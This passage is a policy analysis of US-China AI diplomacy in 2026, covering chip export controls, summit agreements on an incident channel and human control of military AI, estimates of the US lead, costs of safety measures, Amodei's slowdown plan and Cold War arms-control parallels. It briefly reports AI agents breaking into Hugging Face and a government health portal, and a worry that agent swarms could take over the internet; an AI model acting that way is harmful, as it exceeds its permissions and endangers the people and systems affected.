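After Trump opened sales of the considerably more powerful H200 to China in December 2025, the United States cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy it, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But by the Beijing summit in mid-May Nvidia had delivered none, according to Tech Times (2026). The Chinese government appeared to be discouraging purchases, partly because of the 25 per cent fee and a requirement that the chips pass through American territory on the way. Lutnick told a Senate hearing that Beijing wanted investment to go to Chinese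 chips instead. Six months later Bessent still saw "a paucity of orders", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

The decision to allow H200 sales has so far reduced the United States' lead less than critics feared. It has also given the United States little leverage, since China has little reason to make concessions for permission to buy chips it is telling its own companies to avoid. The Chinese government cares more about advanced chips that it can't yet replace. Trump said on 20 November that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and that he would accept selling none, though he added that China would then make its own.

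### What the first AI talks achieved

The Biden administration tightened chip controls while seeking talks with China on AI. It expanded the controls in October 2023, and a month later Biden and Xi agreed to open a dialogue on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round while Biden was in office.

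The statement that Biden and Xi made in November 2024 on human control of nuclear weapons remains the two countries' most precise agreement on AI, since it specifies a single decision and who should make it. It also required little of either country, because the United States had declared the same policy in 2022 and China did not have to reveal or dismantle anything.

Biden gained little, but he did so without suspending his chip controls. However, his next major round of controls came two weeks after the nuclear statement, so officials may have waited until after the meeting. If they did, they deferred the measure by weeks, whereas Commerce left Megaspeed alone for about a year.

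### What the 2026 summits achieved

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. The Beijing meeting produced no agreement on AI. Trump told reporters on the flight home that the two had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails". When asked which ones, he said "the guardrails that we talk about all the time". Before the meeting, a White House official had said that the aim was to open a conversation, and that nobody had yet decided how formal any channel would be.

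By September the plan was more specific. The weekend before the Washington summit, Bessent worked on an incident channel with Chinese officials at a round of trade consultations, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described as candid and constructive. The same people were discussing AI accidents and tariffs, which makes it easy to trade one for the other. MacCarthy and Schonander hoped to prevent such trades by keeping export controls off the agenda of safety talks.

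The summit produced two commitments on AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, describes a dialogue on risks and benefits, due to meet by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Chinese list of results, published in Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), includes both, although it calls the technology AI while the White House says the leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence". The two accounts match on substance, which helps because each government has now told its own public about the same commitments.

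Neither account explains which incidents would count or what one side would have to tell the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, expected the two sides to concentrate on accidents that injure people or do great economic damage, such as an AI system mistakenly attacking a hospital's computers and forcing it to close. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy interviewed for the same article, thought that an autonomous agent breaking into computer systems in the other country was a likely trigger. This had become a realistic worry after agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July and, according to the Australian government, an OpenAI agent breached one of its health data portals.

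Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need a domestic system that requires its major AI companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise officials might learn of an accident too late to warn anyone, or not at all. This creates a problem for a government that defers domestic rules to compete and then negotiates an incident channel with its competitor. The American scheme for frontier models is voluntary, so an American official could promise to pass on warnings that no federal rule requires companies to give.

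In a speech on 10 November, Bessent set out broader aims for the dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and he wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reported that the leaders would work out the details in Shenzhen on 19 November.

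The Shenzhen meeting lasted about an hour. Its main new result was a principle about military AI, which Bessent announced the next day. He first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version is much weaker. Unlike the first, it would allow a commander to approve an operation and leave every later choice of target to a machine. Xi spoke more generally, calling on both countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the commitment will work.

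On the same day, Trump made a larger announcement, saying that AI might be "too super" and that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) calls this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China. It links the timing to technology outages in the United States that had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. But Trump gave no details. He told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have safeguards at least on a minimal basis, but when asked what "minimal" meant, he replied that they had not gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*.

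A promise of joint guardrails could even prolong a deferral. An official who opposes a domestic testing rule can now argue that the country should wait for the joint version, which has no announced date.

It is unclear whether the dialogue has met in the form the two governments announced. The reports from Shenzhen describe a conversation between the presidents. A separate round between officials in November would have been the first sign that the arrangement works without the presidents. The next opportunity for talks is the G20 summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News about two weeks before the summit that Xi would come, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026), and Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα* says the two are expected to meet privately there. As of early December, the dialogue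 had produced no results.

The Biden and Trump administrations got fairly similar results from their talks. Each got a dialogue and a principle about human control, and Trump also got the incident channel, which could be the most useful item if officials ever define it. Biden kept tightening chip controls while Trump mostly held back, so this comparison gives little support to the idea that holding back produces better safety agreements. The comparison is crude, though, because AI systems were far more capable in 2026 and had caused public incidents, which gave both governments more reason to talk regardless of chip controls.

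### The November chip rule as a test

On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department took a step officials had avoided for a year. It restricted exports of advanced chips to data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing capacity to companies from countries under an American arms embargo, including China. Chinese developers had been renting such chips abroad because they could not import them. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented overseas data centres and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips, Hindustan Times reports. The rule was thus aimed at a far larger source of computing power than smuggling, which Megaspeed is suspected of.

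Commerce had resisted such a rule for some time, according to CNN's sources, while Bessent, Rubio and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer pushed for it. Some American officials expected China to wait until after Trump's visit to respond, because it would not want a tense meeting. That would be a reason to act before a summit, since the host government also wants it to go well and may be least willing to retaliate in the last days before the meeting. The usual argument is for waiting, and Trump had said that nobody should insult China just before a visit.

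China's Commerce Ministry protested that the rule violated understandings between the two leaders and warned of countermeasures if Washington went ahead with it. The summit took place anyway, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes hand-holding and a brief hug. On 24 November, China extended the suspension of its minerals ban, three days before the suspension would have lapsed. The same day, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines announced an order for 50 Boeing jets, which helped meet a pledge from the May summit.

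The minerals decision is the most informative evidence here, because China could have retaliated simply by letting the suspension expire, without announcing anything new, and it chose not to. If the fear behind the Megaspeed delay had been well founded, a much broader measure at a much more sensitive moment should have caused a rupture, but it had not done so by the end of the month.

Still, the episode has several other explanations. Nvidia reinstated Huang, who had resigned, on 23 November after Trump lobbied for his return. Huang is one of the best-known American supporters of selling chips to China, and Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, called his return "a huge victory" for the Chinese. Wilder thought they had probably planned the minerals extension before then but might have announced it early to send Trump a message. Xi also has a reason to keep relations calm as he prepares for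 a leadership congress in 2027. And China may be waiting to see whether the United States enforces the rule. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said that Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce but "retains a re-escalation switch if Washington's next chip move goes further".

China did retaliate against earlier American measures, with the minerals ban in December 2024 and the rare-earth controls in October 2025, so the record is two serious retaliations and one episode of restraint. Lutnick's reported fear in the autumn of 2025 was reasonable because China had just retaliated. But by November 2026 the truce was a year old, and China risked losing tariff relief and a planned trip to Florida if it retaliated again, so the same measure may have been riskier a year earlier.

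The November rule weakens the claim that any serious security measure will wreck the talks, but it isn't proof that China will tolerate the next one. A US investigation into Chinese manufacturing overcapacity could lead to new tariffs around the end of the year, shortly before the truce expires. If China then retaliates, it will be hard to tell which measure it is responding to.

### Should the United States protect the relationship?

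Bessent has made the best-developed official case for protecting the relationship. He argues that the two countries will keep competing but need to recognise "where common purpose must prevail over competing interests". An accident with a powerful model could look like an attack, and each side would want to be able to ask the other quickly what had happened. Triolo thinks the incident channel could remain useful when tensions are high, which is when officials would need it most. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) similarly thought the working groups from the Washington summit could stop disputes from escalating, even though the summit produced no major breakthrough.

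This is a good argument for talking to China but a weaker one for delaying a particular measure, because that also requires some reason to think the measure would end the talks. Bessent doesn't seem to believe such measures would, since he wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List and pushed for the November chip rule while negotiating the incident channel.

Shortly before the Beijing summit, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that China "will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety". McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden, cited that administration's dialogue with China. He says American technical experts wanted to discuss safety, while their Chinese counterparts concentrated on export controls. He concluded that China's first priority was to catch up with the United States.

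McGuire has direct knowledge of that policy, but his evidence fits another interpretation. Chinese officials may have raised chip controls because they sincerely considered them the most important AI dispute between the two governments. Bad faith would mean making promises they did not intend to keep, and they made no promises in Geneva. China has since agreed to the nuclear statement and the incident channel while most American chip controls were in force. But both commitments required very little of China, so they are weak evidence of good faith.

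McGuire wants the talks to continue. He thinks dialogue can help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence, and he judged that September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. He wants the talks to deal only with AI safety and the United States to keep its export controls in place during them. He called the November rule "the first good-faith effort" in eighteen months to close gaps in those controls.

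His advice does not really depend on his charge of bad faith. If China only wants chips, the United States gains no safety by holding back controls. If China is itself worried about accidents, it has a reason to talk either way. A delay helps AI safety only if China would agree to something useful if Washington waited and would refuse if it did not. The best evidence of this would be a safety commitment that China rejected while a measure was in force and accepted once the United States had suspended it. None of the agreements on AI between 2024 and 2026 clearly fits that description, though the exchange over rare earths shows that China makes such bargains in trade.

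## How much of a lead would a safety measure cost?

Most of the safety measures that governments have considered would reduce the United States' lead over China only slightly, because they delay the release of a finished model while its developer keeps building the next one. A pause in training would reduce the lead far more. Most estimates of the lead fall between four and nine months, and they differ partly because they measure different things.

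### The competition argument at its strongest

The case for deferral is stronger when the lead is shorter. David Sacks said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. If he is right, a rule that delayed American developers by three months would use up a third to a half of their lead.

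China also has little reason to wait while its rival slows down. Dario Amodei favours regulation, but he told ChinaTalk it was "absolutely correct" that China would "just jump ahead" if the United States slowed itself. Anthropic argues that the political systems that lead in AI can shape the rules and norms that govern it. If Chinese developers took the lead, American safety rules would no longer apply to the most capable models.

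Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* adds that "every month of lead will matter for safety too". On this view, a government that uses up its lead on safety measures today may have none left when models become more dangerous. The worry has grown now that AI systems help build their successors, because a developer that falls behind might keep falling further behind.

This is a serious argument, but its conclusion follows only if the measure delays developers significantly while the rival maintains its pace.

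### How far behind is China?

Researchers usually measure the American lead over China by the age of the American model that the best Chinese model can match. In May 2026, the US government's testing centre found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier (CAISI, 2026).

CAISI's method comes from the theory of school examinations. It gives each AI model *i* an ability θ<sub>i</sub> and each task *j* a difficulty δ<sub>j</sub>. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>j</sub>), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI fitted these values to results from 16 benchmarks and 35 models, which put all the models on one scale. On that scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had more than ten times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task,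 so a lag of eight months can mean a large difference in ability.

The estimated gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its own technical report, the same model looks only about two months behind. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results and included some that aren't public, so its figure deserves more weight.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which came out in June, was closer to the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall capabilities similar to those of a model OpenAI had released six months earlier. In cybersecurity it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

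Britain's AI Security Institute published a similar result in July. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro trail closed models by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for the open-weight models the institute had tested through most of 2025. (Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, unlike a closed one.) The institute gave the models 70 short tasks, then a simulated attack on a corporate network that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. DeepSeek's model did worse in the simulated attack than an American model that was seven months older and not itself at the frontier, so DeepSeek's model may be more than 7 months behind. The institute warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from these tests.

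When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the best American models in one coding comparison. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind in cybersecurity. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and never achieved the most serious kind of software exploit in 41 attempts. The testers did not estimate the gap in months. By September, Kimi K3 had fallen from third to ninth in one general ranking, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

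The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reports a more recent Epoch figure of six to seven months, based on the open-weight GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5. He also cites Mozilla's estimate of three to six months, and thinks the gap could grow to nine. Open-weight models from all countries lag closed ones by four to eight months, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

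Epoch measures the lead from public release dates, which probably understates the American lead. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, whereas Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds about two months for this, which would make the lead roughly nine months.

Six or seven months looks like a reasonable central estimate for the US lead over China in general AI capabilities, with perhaps a shorter lead in cybersecurity. Some analysts think the gap is almost gone. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence found the top Chinese models just 3 per cent behind on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). But a gap in test scores doesn't measure the lead in months, and scores bunch together when a test is too easy for the best models.

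### What would a review use up?

If all American development stopped during a government review while Chinese developers continued at full speed, each day of review would shorten the American lead by a day. Counting 30 days to a month, a 30-day review would use up 14 to 25 per cent of a lead of 4 to 7 months, and a 90-day review would use up 43 to 75 per cent. Four 30-day reviews would use up all of a four-month lead.

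Neither the 90-day draft of Trump's order nor the 30-day version he signed would have caused such large losses, because a developer can keep training its next model while a release is delayed. If only the release is delayed, the lead may shrink by almost nothing.

The company still earns nothing from the delayed model in the meantime, and it learns later how customers use it. A very long delay could also slow development by reducing the money available for chips. Chinese companies would not necessarily pick up the lost sales, according to ChinaTalk. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, 80,000 Hours reports.

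A release delay might even widen the American lead, because Chinese developers learn from American models. One method is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. ChinaTalk prefers the broader term "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding behind the leader. Drafting also includes copying proven techniques, stealing secrets and buying training data once the price has fallen. If American companies held their models back for another six months, their Chinese competitors would have to wait six months longer to learn from them.

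The leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, according to figures that ChinaTalk reports from the Institute for Progress (IFP), the think tank that forecast China's use of rented chips. On past trends, that should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation lets the Chinese developers recover about 6.5 of those months, leaving roughly the gap that Epoch observes. The evidence is scarce, and the conversion from computing power to time is uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a smaller, tenfold advantage and still estimates a lead of one to two years.

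IFP's figures also allow a rough estimate of how much of its lead the United States would lose by limiting its computing power. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling would be worth a little over three months. If American developers gave up half their computing power, the 13 months would fall to just under 10. The effect on the actual lead depends on how much drafting reduces that advantage. If drafting still took off a fixed 6.5 months, about half of the current lead would disappear. If it always halved the advantage, the lead would shrink by only about a quarter. Either result fits ChinaTalk's conclusion that limits on inputs would eliminate a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it.

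A short pause would benefit less from this effect than a long one, because when the pause began, Chinese developers could still learn from American models months ahead of their own. The day-for-day calculation is therefore fairly accurate for a 30-day stop in training but probably too pessimistic for a year-long slowdown.

mtslive's *America First* also argues that American companies could coordinate slower releases and still keep their lead, although it calls this speculation. Politically, release delays have a drawback. Public rankings include only models that are already out, so every month of delay would make the United States look a month closer to losing, even if its position had not changed.

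### Which measures cost most?

Comparable figures are hard to find, so the ranking below, from cheapest to most expensive, rests on what each measure makes developers wait for.

| Measure | What has to wait | Probable cost to the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Almost nothing, since staff write reports alongside other work | Close to zero |
| Pre-release testing | Release of the tested model | Close to zero if training continues |
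| Outside audits | Some engineering work, while staff give auditors time and access | Small but continuous |
| Security against theft | Everyday research, if few people may handle the model | Moderate, but the rival also has less to copy |
| Pause in training | More capable models | Up to a day for each day of the pause |

The order of the middle three could change with the details. An audit would delay a company as much as a pause if the company had to stop training until the auditor approved. Testing can also cause a delay longer than the official testing period if it finds a serious flaw, because the developer must then fix it, though the developer would presumably want to do that anyway.

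### What have existing rules cost?

Laws already in force provide only indirect evidence. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical incidents, generally within 15 days. In April, UK AISI saw some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The law may have slowed the companies slightly, but any delay was too small to be obvious.

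In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth €170,000, and verification another €3,000 to €7,500. This forecast predates the law and provides little evidence about frontier models.

China is a more useful comparison because its rules apply to the companies the United States fears. Since August 2023, developers have had to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. Since September 2025, they have also had to label AI-generated content. Research and internal use are exempt from the registration rules, so a developer can keep improving its models while it waits for approval.

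Registration can delay a release. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only at the end of August, after regulators had approved it. The usual delay is shorter, since officials were still writing the rules for most of that time. The requirement has not kept companies out of the market, which now has more than 1,100 large language models, according to The Business Times. And in 2026 DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot released their strongest models within about three months of one another.

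A country can therefore require approval before release and still have developers who advance quickly. The Chinese record is good evidence of how much registration and labelling slow developers, but weak evidence of how much thorough testing for cyber or biological risks would, because Chinese regulators have concentrated on political content and public opinion more than on dangerous capabilities. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 never refused to help in ten tests of developing software exploits. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did.

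The United States has also tried something close to a compulsory release delay. According to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026), the White House banned two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks in June 2026 because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. In July Fable 5 still ranked ahead of Kimi K3, the best Chinese model. Anthropic therefore kept its lead over Chinese developers despite the ban, though one short ban is not conclusive evidence.

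### Measures that protect a lead

A safety measure can also prevent a larger loss of lead than it causes. The Korea Times reports that on 8 September the FBI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation of American models. If distillation gains China 6.5 months, and the gain is proportional to the amount of distillation, then halving it would add more than three months to the American lead, slightly more than a 90-day stop in all development would take away.

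To limit distillation, Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect customers who are extracting it, ChinaTalk reports. Anthropic says early evidence suggests these safeguards cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. Resellers in China already offer access through overseas proxies. In programming, where China seems to have copied most, customers can still see the code a model writes and the actions it takes.

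A supporter of deferral could accept these as security measures while still rejecting safety tests. But the two overlap. A company that checks who its customers are and watches for suspicious use can catch both a hacker and a distiller, and guarding a model closely makes it harder for either to steal.

Safety tests can protect a lead by preventing incidents that would prompt a government to intervene. The June ban is a small example. It began with doubts about whether Anthropic's safeguards worked, which earlier testing by the government might have settled before release. After a real disaster, a ban could last much longer than 30 days. Nobody can say how likely that is, so an estimate of testing's effect on a lead should weigh some of the avoided delay, but not all of it, against the days that testing takes.

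### Amodei's plan for a slowdown

The most prominent proposal to slow down came from the head of a company that would have to do so. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI's growing role in building new models and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face had convinced him that safety work could no longer keep up. He believes that if developers spent "an extra year or two" on safety before models reach critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

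Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic has since begun to do. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei does not want training to stop altogether, and he expects that progress "will still seem fast".

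He also wants to keep the lead over China as large as possible while this happens. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that he would do this by ending AI chip sales to China and penalising distillation. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds restrictions on chipmaking equipment and stronger protection against model theft.

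Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei accepting that democracies can't slow down by more than their lead without letting China pass them. This limit is hard to reconcile with his year or two of delay. If the lead is seven months and American developers delay by twelve, they would reach a critical level five months after Chinese developers who keep their speed. With ChinaTalk's estimate of nine months, they would reach it three months after. If China could no longer draft off American developers at all, its lag of 13 to 14 months would cover a one-year delay, but not a two-year one.

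The plan therefore needs a longer lead first. Anthropic hopes tighter controls will produce a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would almost exactly cover the slowdown. But controls on new chips do not remove the ones China already has, and Amodei worries that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. The extra lead might therefore come too late to allow the slowdown. A slowdown of only a few months would fit within the present lead.

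Sacks called the plan an attempt at "regulatory capture", in which established companies use rules to hold back newer ones. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that China's state-run Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb the country's AI development and preserve an American monopoly. That reaction was predictable, because the plan requires China's cooperation while cutting it off from chips. Alberto thinks China is too far behind for the slowdown to endanger the Western lead.

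Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026) questions why a small lead in frontier models would matter so much. It points out that manufacturing, energy and alliances also contribute to national power, and finds Amodei's warning about a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. His follow-up essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposed that legislation should include outside testing, audits, and speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own development. The blogger thezvi replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that even Anthropic's standard of safety is "still woefully inadequate".

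Qian raises the most damaging objection to building a bigger lead before slowing down. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer, and their policies implied "the larger, the better". Without a number, a government can always say that the lead is still too small. A seven-month lead might seem too short today, and if controls raised it to fourteen months, officials could point to China's factories or power stations and ask for more.

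## What happened when earlier arms-control measures were held back?

During the Cold War, delaying arms-control measures hurt the United States in at least one important case and may have helped it in another. President Richard Nixon refused to stop testing missiles with several warheads, and the Soviet Union had its own within a few years. He also kept building an anti-missile system so that he could trade it away, and he got a treaty. The United States took two other measures before the Soviet Union had agreed to anything in return. John F. Kennedy paused atmospheric nuclear tests in 1963, and Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969. A treaty followed each of them, but the Soviet Union secretly violated the one on biological weapons.

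### Bargaining chips

Advocates of bargaining chips assume that a rival will make concessions only for something it can't get without them. If the United States had cancelled a missile on its own, Soviet negotiators would have had no reason to give up anything in return. On this view, it is better to build the weapon, or credibly threaten to, and then offer to stop in exchange for concessions.

Cooper (2025), who used to work on arms control at the Pentagon, defends the theory at length in *The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip*. He wants the United States to race just enough to convince Russia and China that neither can win, while offering a treaty that would leave all three roughly equal.

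One of his main examples is the dispute over missiles in Europe. In 1979 NATO announced that it would respond to new Soviet SS-20 missiles by deploying almost 600 American ones starting in 1983, which left four years to negotiate. The Soviet Union walked out of the talks when the deployments began. In January 1985 it agreed to return, and in 1987 the two countries banned the whole class of missile. The Soviet Union destroyed about 1,750 missiles and the United States 846.

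Woolf (2020), in *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization*, doubts that the deployments deserve most of the credit. She points out that the Soviets first responded by leaving the talks, and that Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in March 1985, had his own political and economic reasons for wanting arms control. Cooper replies that Moscow had agreed to return before Gorbachev took over. But the largest Soviet concessions came later, under Gorbachev, so the deployments may be a better explanation for the talks resuming than for how much they achieved.

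A weapons programme works as a bargaining chip only if the rival believes it will continue without a deal and stop with one. Woolf sees some contradiction in using a weapon both as proof of commitment and as something to give away. The two uses are compatible in principle, but the officers and legislators whose support the weapon needs may not want to give it up.

A country's willingness to limit its weapons also depends on who is ahead. In the 1960s, when the United States had far more nuclear weapons, President Lyndon Johnson proposed a freeze and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1980s the Soviet Union had the larger arsenal and, as Cooper observes, the two sides had switched positions, with Moscow favoring a freeze and Washington opposing it. Similarly, China now says it is staying out of nuclear arms talks because its arsenal is still far smaller than the American and Russian ones.

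A rival that is far behind has a reason to want limits on the leader, but it also has a reason to refuse any agreement that would keep it behind. This is a problem for Anthropic's argument that safety talks with China would go best if the United States had a large lead.

### Osgood's small steps

Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, observed that each superpower copied the other's hostile moves, and he thought they might copy friendly ones too. *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit* (1961) reports a talk in which he gave a recent example. After the Soviet Union released the crew of an American RB-47 reconnaissance plane, Kennedy repeated that U-2 spy flights over Soviet territory had ended.

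In his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, Osgood turned this into a method he called "graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction", or GRIT. A state announces a small concession in advance and invites the rival to reciprocate, but makes the concession whether or not the rival agrees. It carries out the step on schedule, where the rival can observe it. If the rival reciprocates, the next step can be larger. If the rival takes advantage, the state stops or retaliates. The state never concedes so much that it can't defend itself.

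Each step in his proposal is limited and the state can reverse it, so the proposal is much less risky than unilateral disarmament, though the two are easily confused. It would still fail in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, but over many rounds a small concession can be worth making just to find out how the rival responds. Someone who favors holding measures back as bargaining chips would say the state has thrown away leverage to learn this.

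### Multiple-warhead missiles

MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles) allow one missile to carry several nuclear warheads and send each to a different target. They made a surprise attack more tempting, because a few missiles could destroy many of the other side's missiles in their silos. The United States began testing them in August 1968, partly so it could overwhelm Soviet missile defences.

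Nixon held back a mutual halt to MIRV tests. In 1969 Gerard Smith, his chief arms negotiator, proposed that both countries "stop where we are" by freezing missile launchers and banning MIRVs and anti-missile systems. There was still time, since by June the United States had carried out only seven MIRV tests on its Minuteman missiles and had scheduled 21 more for the following year. The tests continued after the Senate voted 72 to 6 in April 1970 for a resolution calling for an immediate suspension of the deployment of offensive and defensive strategic weapons.

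*Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) is an account of Nixon's reasons based on declassified American records. Nixon wanted to preserve a technological edge now that the Soviet Union was catching up in numbers. His national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, warned that a moratorium would limit his options on strategic arms. Both men also wanted to make progress on arms control conditional on Soviet help in ending the Vietnam War, though Moscow turned out to have limited influence over North Vietnam in the peace talks.

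So bargaining was one motive, but MIRVs were a poor bargaining chip because Nixon did not want to give them up. He told Kissinger privately that they were the only issue "we really want to hold the line on". By this report's definition, his refusal was partly a rejection on the merits.

Demanding inspections gave the Nixon administration a way to refuse a MIRV ban without appearing to. Satellites and radar could observe MIRV tests, but once a missile was in its silo, nobody outside could tell how many warheads it carried. A test ban could therefore be monitored from a distance, while a deployment ban would have required on-site inspections, which Moscow considered too intrusive. In April 1970 the administration offered a MIRV ban that included on-site inspections, and Nixon and Kissinger expected the Soviet Union to reject it. According to Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of*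 (2009), the conditions also included inspections of anti-aircraft missile sites and the dismantling of early-warning radars.

The American proposal would have banned testing and deployment but not production. The Soviet reply would have banned production and deployment but not testing, with no inspections. The United States had nearly finished its tests and the Soviet Union had not started, so each side's proposal allowed the work that side most needed to do.

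The Joint Chiefs of Staff had argued since the Johnson years that a ban would need inspectors. The State Department, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and Kissinger's scientific advisers thought that American intelligence could monitor one without them. The case for relying on intelligence was good while a halt to testing was still possible, but the United States completed its tests that summer. After that, a test ban would have stopped only the Soviet programme.

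The Interim Agreement of 1972 limited missiles but not the warheads on them. It allowed the United States 1,710 long-range land- and submarine-based missiles and the Soviet Union 2,347. The White House could defend the lower American limit because MIRVs, which let one missile carry several warheads to separate targets, gave the United States about 5,900 warheads, compared with 3,700 for the Soviet Union. But the Soviet Union began testing its own MIRVs in 1973 and deploying them in 1974, then added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force. The American advantage lasted four or five years, far longer than any current estimate of the American lead in AI.

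By 1973 Kissinger was seeking the restraint he had earlier refused. He asked the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to halt tests of land-based MIRVs, which would have left the United States with the weapon and the Soviet Union without it. Brezhnev flatly refused. Kissinger considered giving up a new bomber or a new submarine programme in exchange for Soviet concessions. In November 1974, with the arms race already under way, the two sides provisionally agreed to a limit of 1,320 MIRV-equipped launchers each.

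Early the next month Kissinger told reporters, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world". In 1979 he told the Senate that both countries would have been better off without the weapons. In the Arms Control Wonk article, Michael Krepon finds Kissinger's accounts of the original decision a little disingenuous. In July 1970 Kissinger had sent Nixon a memo explaining that American missiles would become vulnerable once the Soviet Union followed with its own MIRVs. So he understood the danger, but he accepted it because MIRVs offset the 200 to 300 new missiles the Soviet Union was deploying each year.

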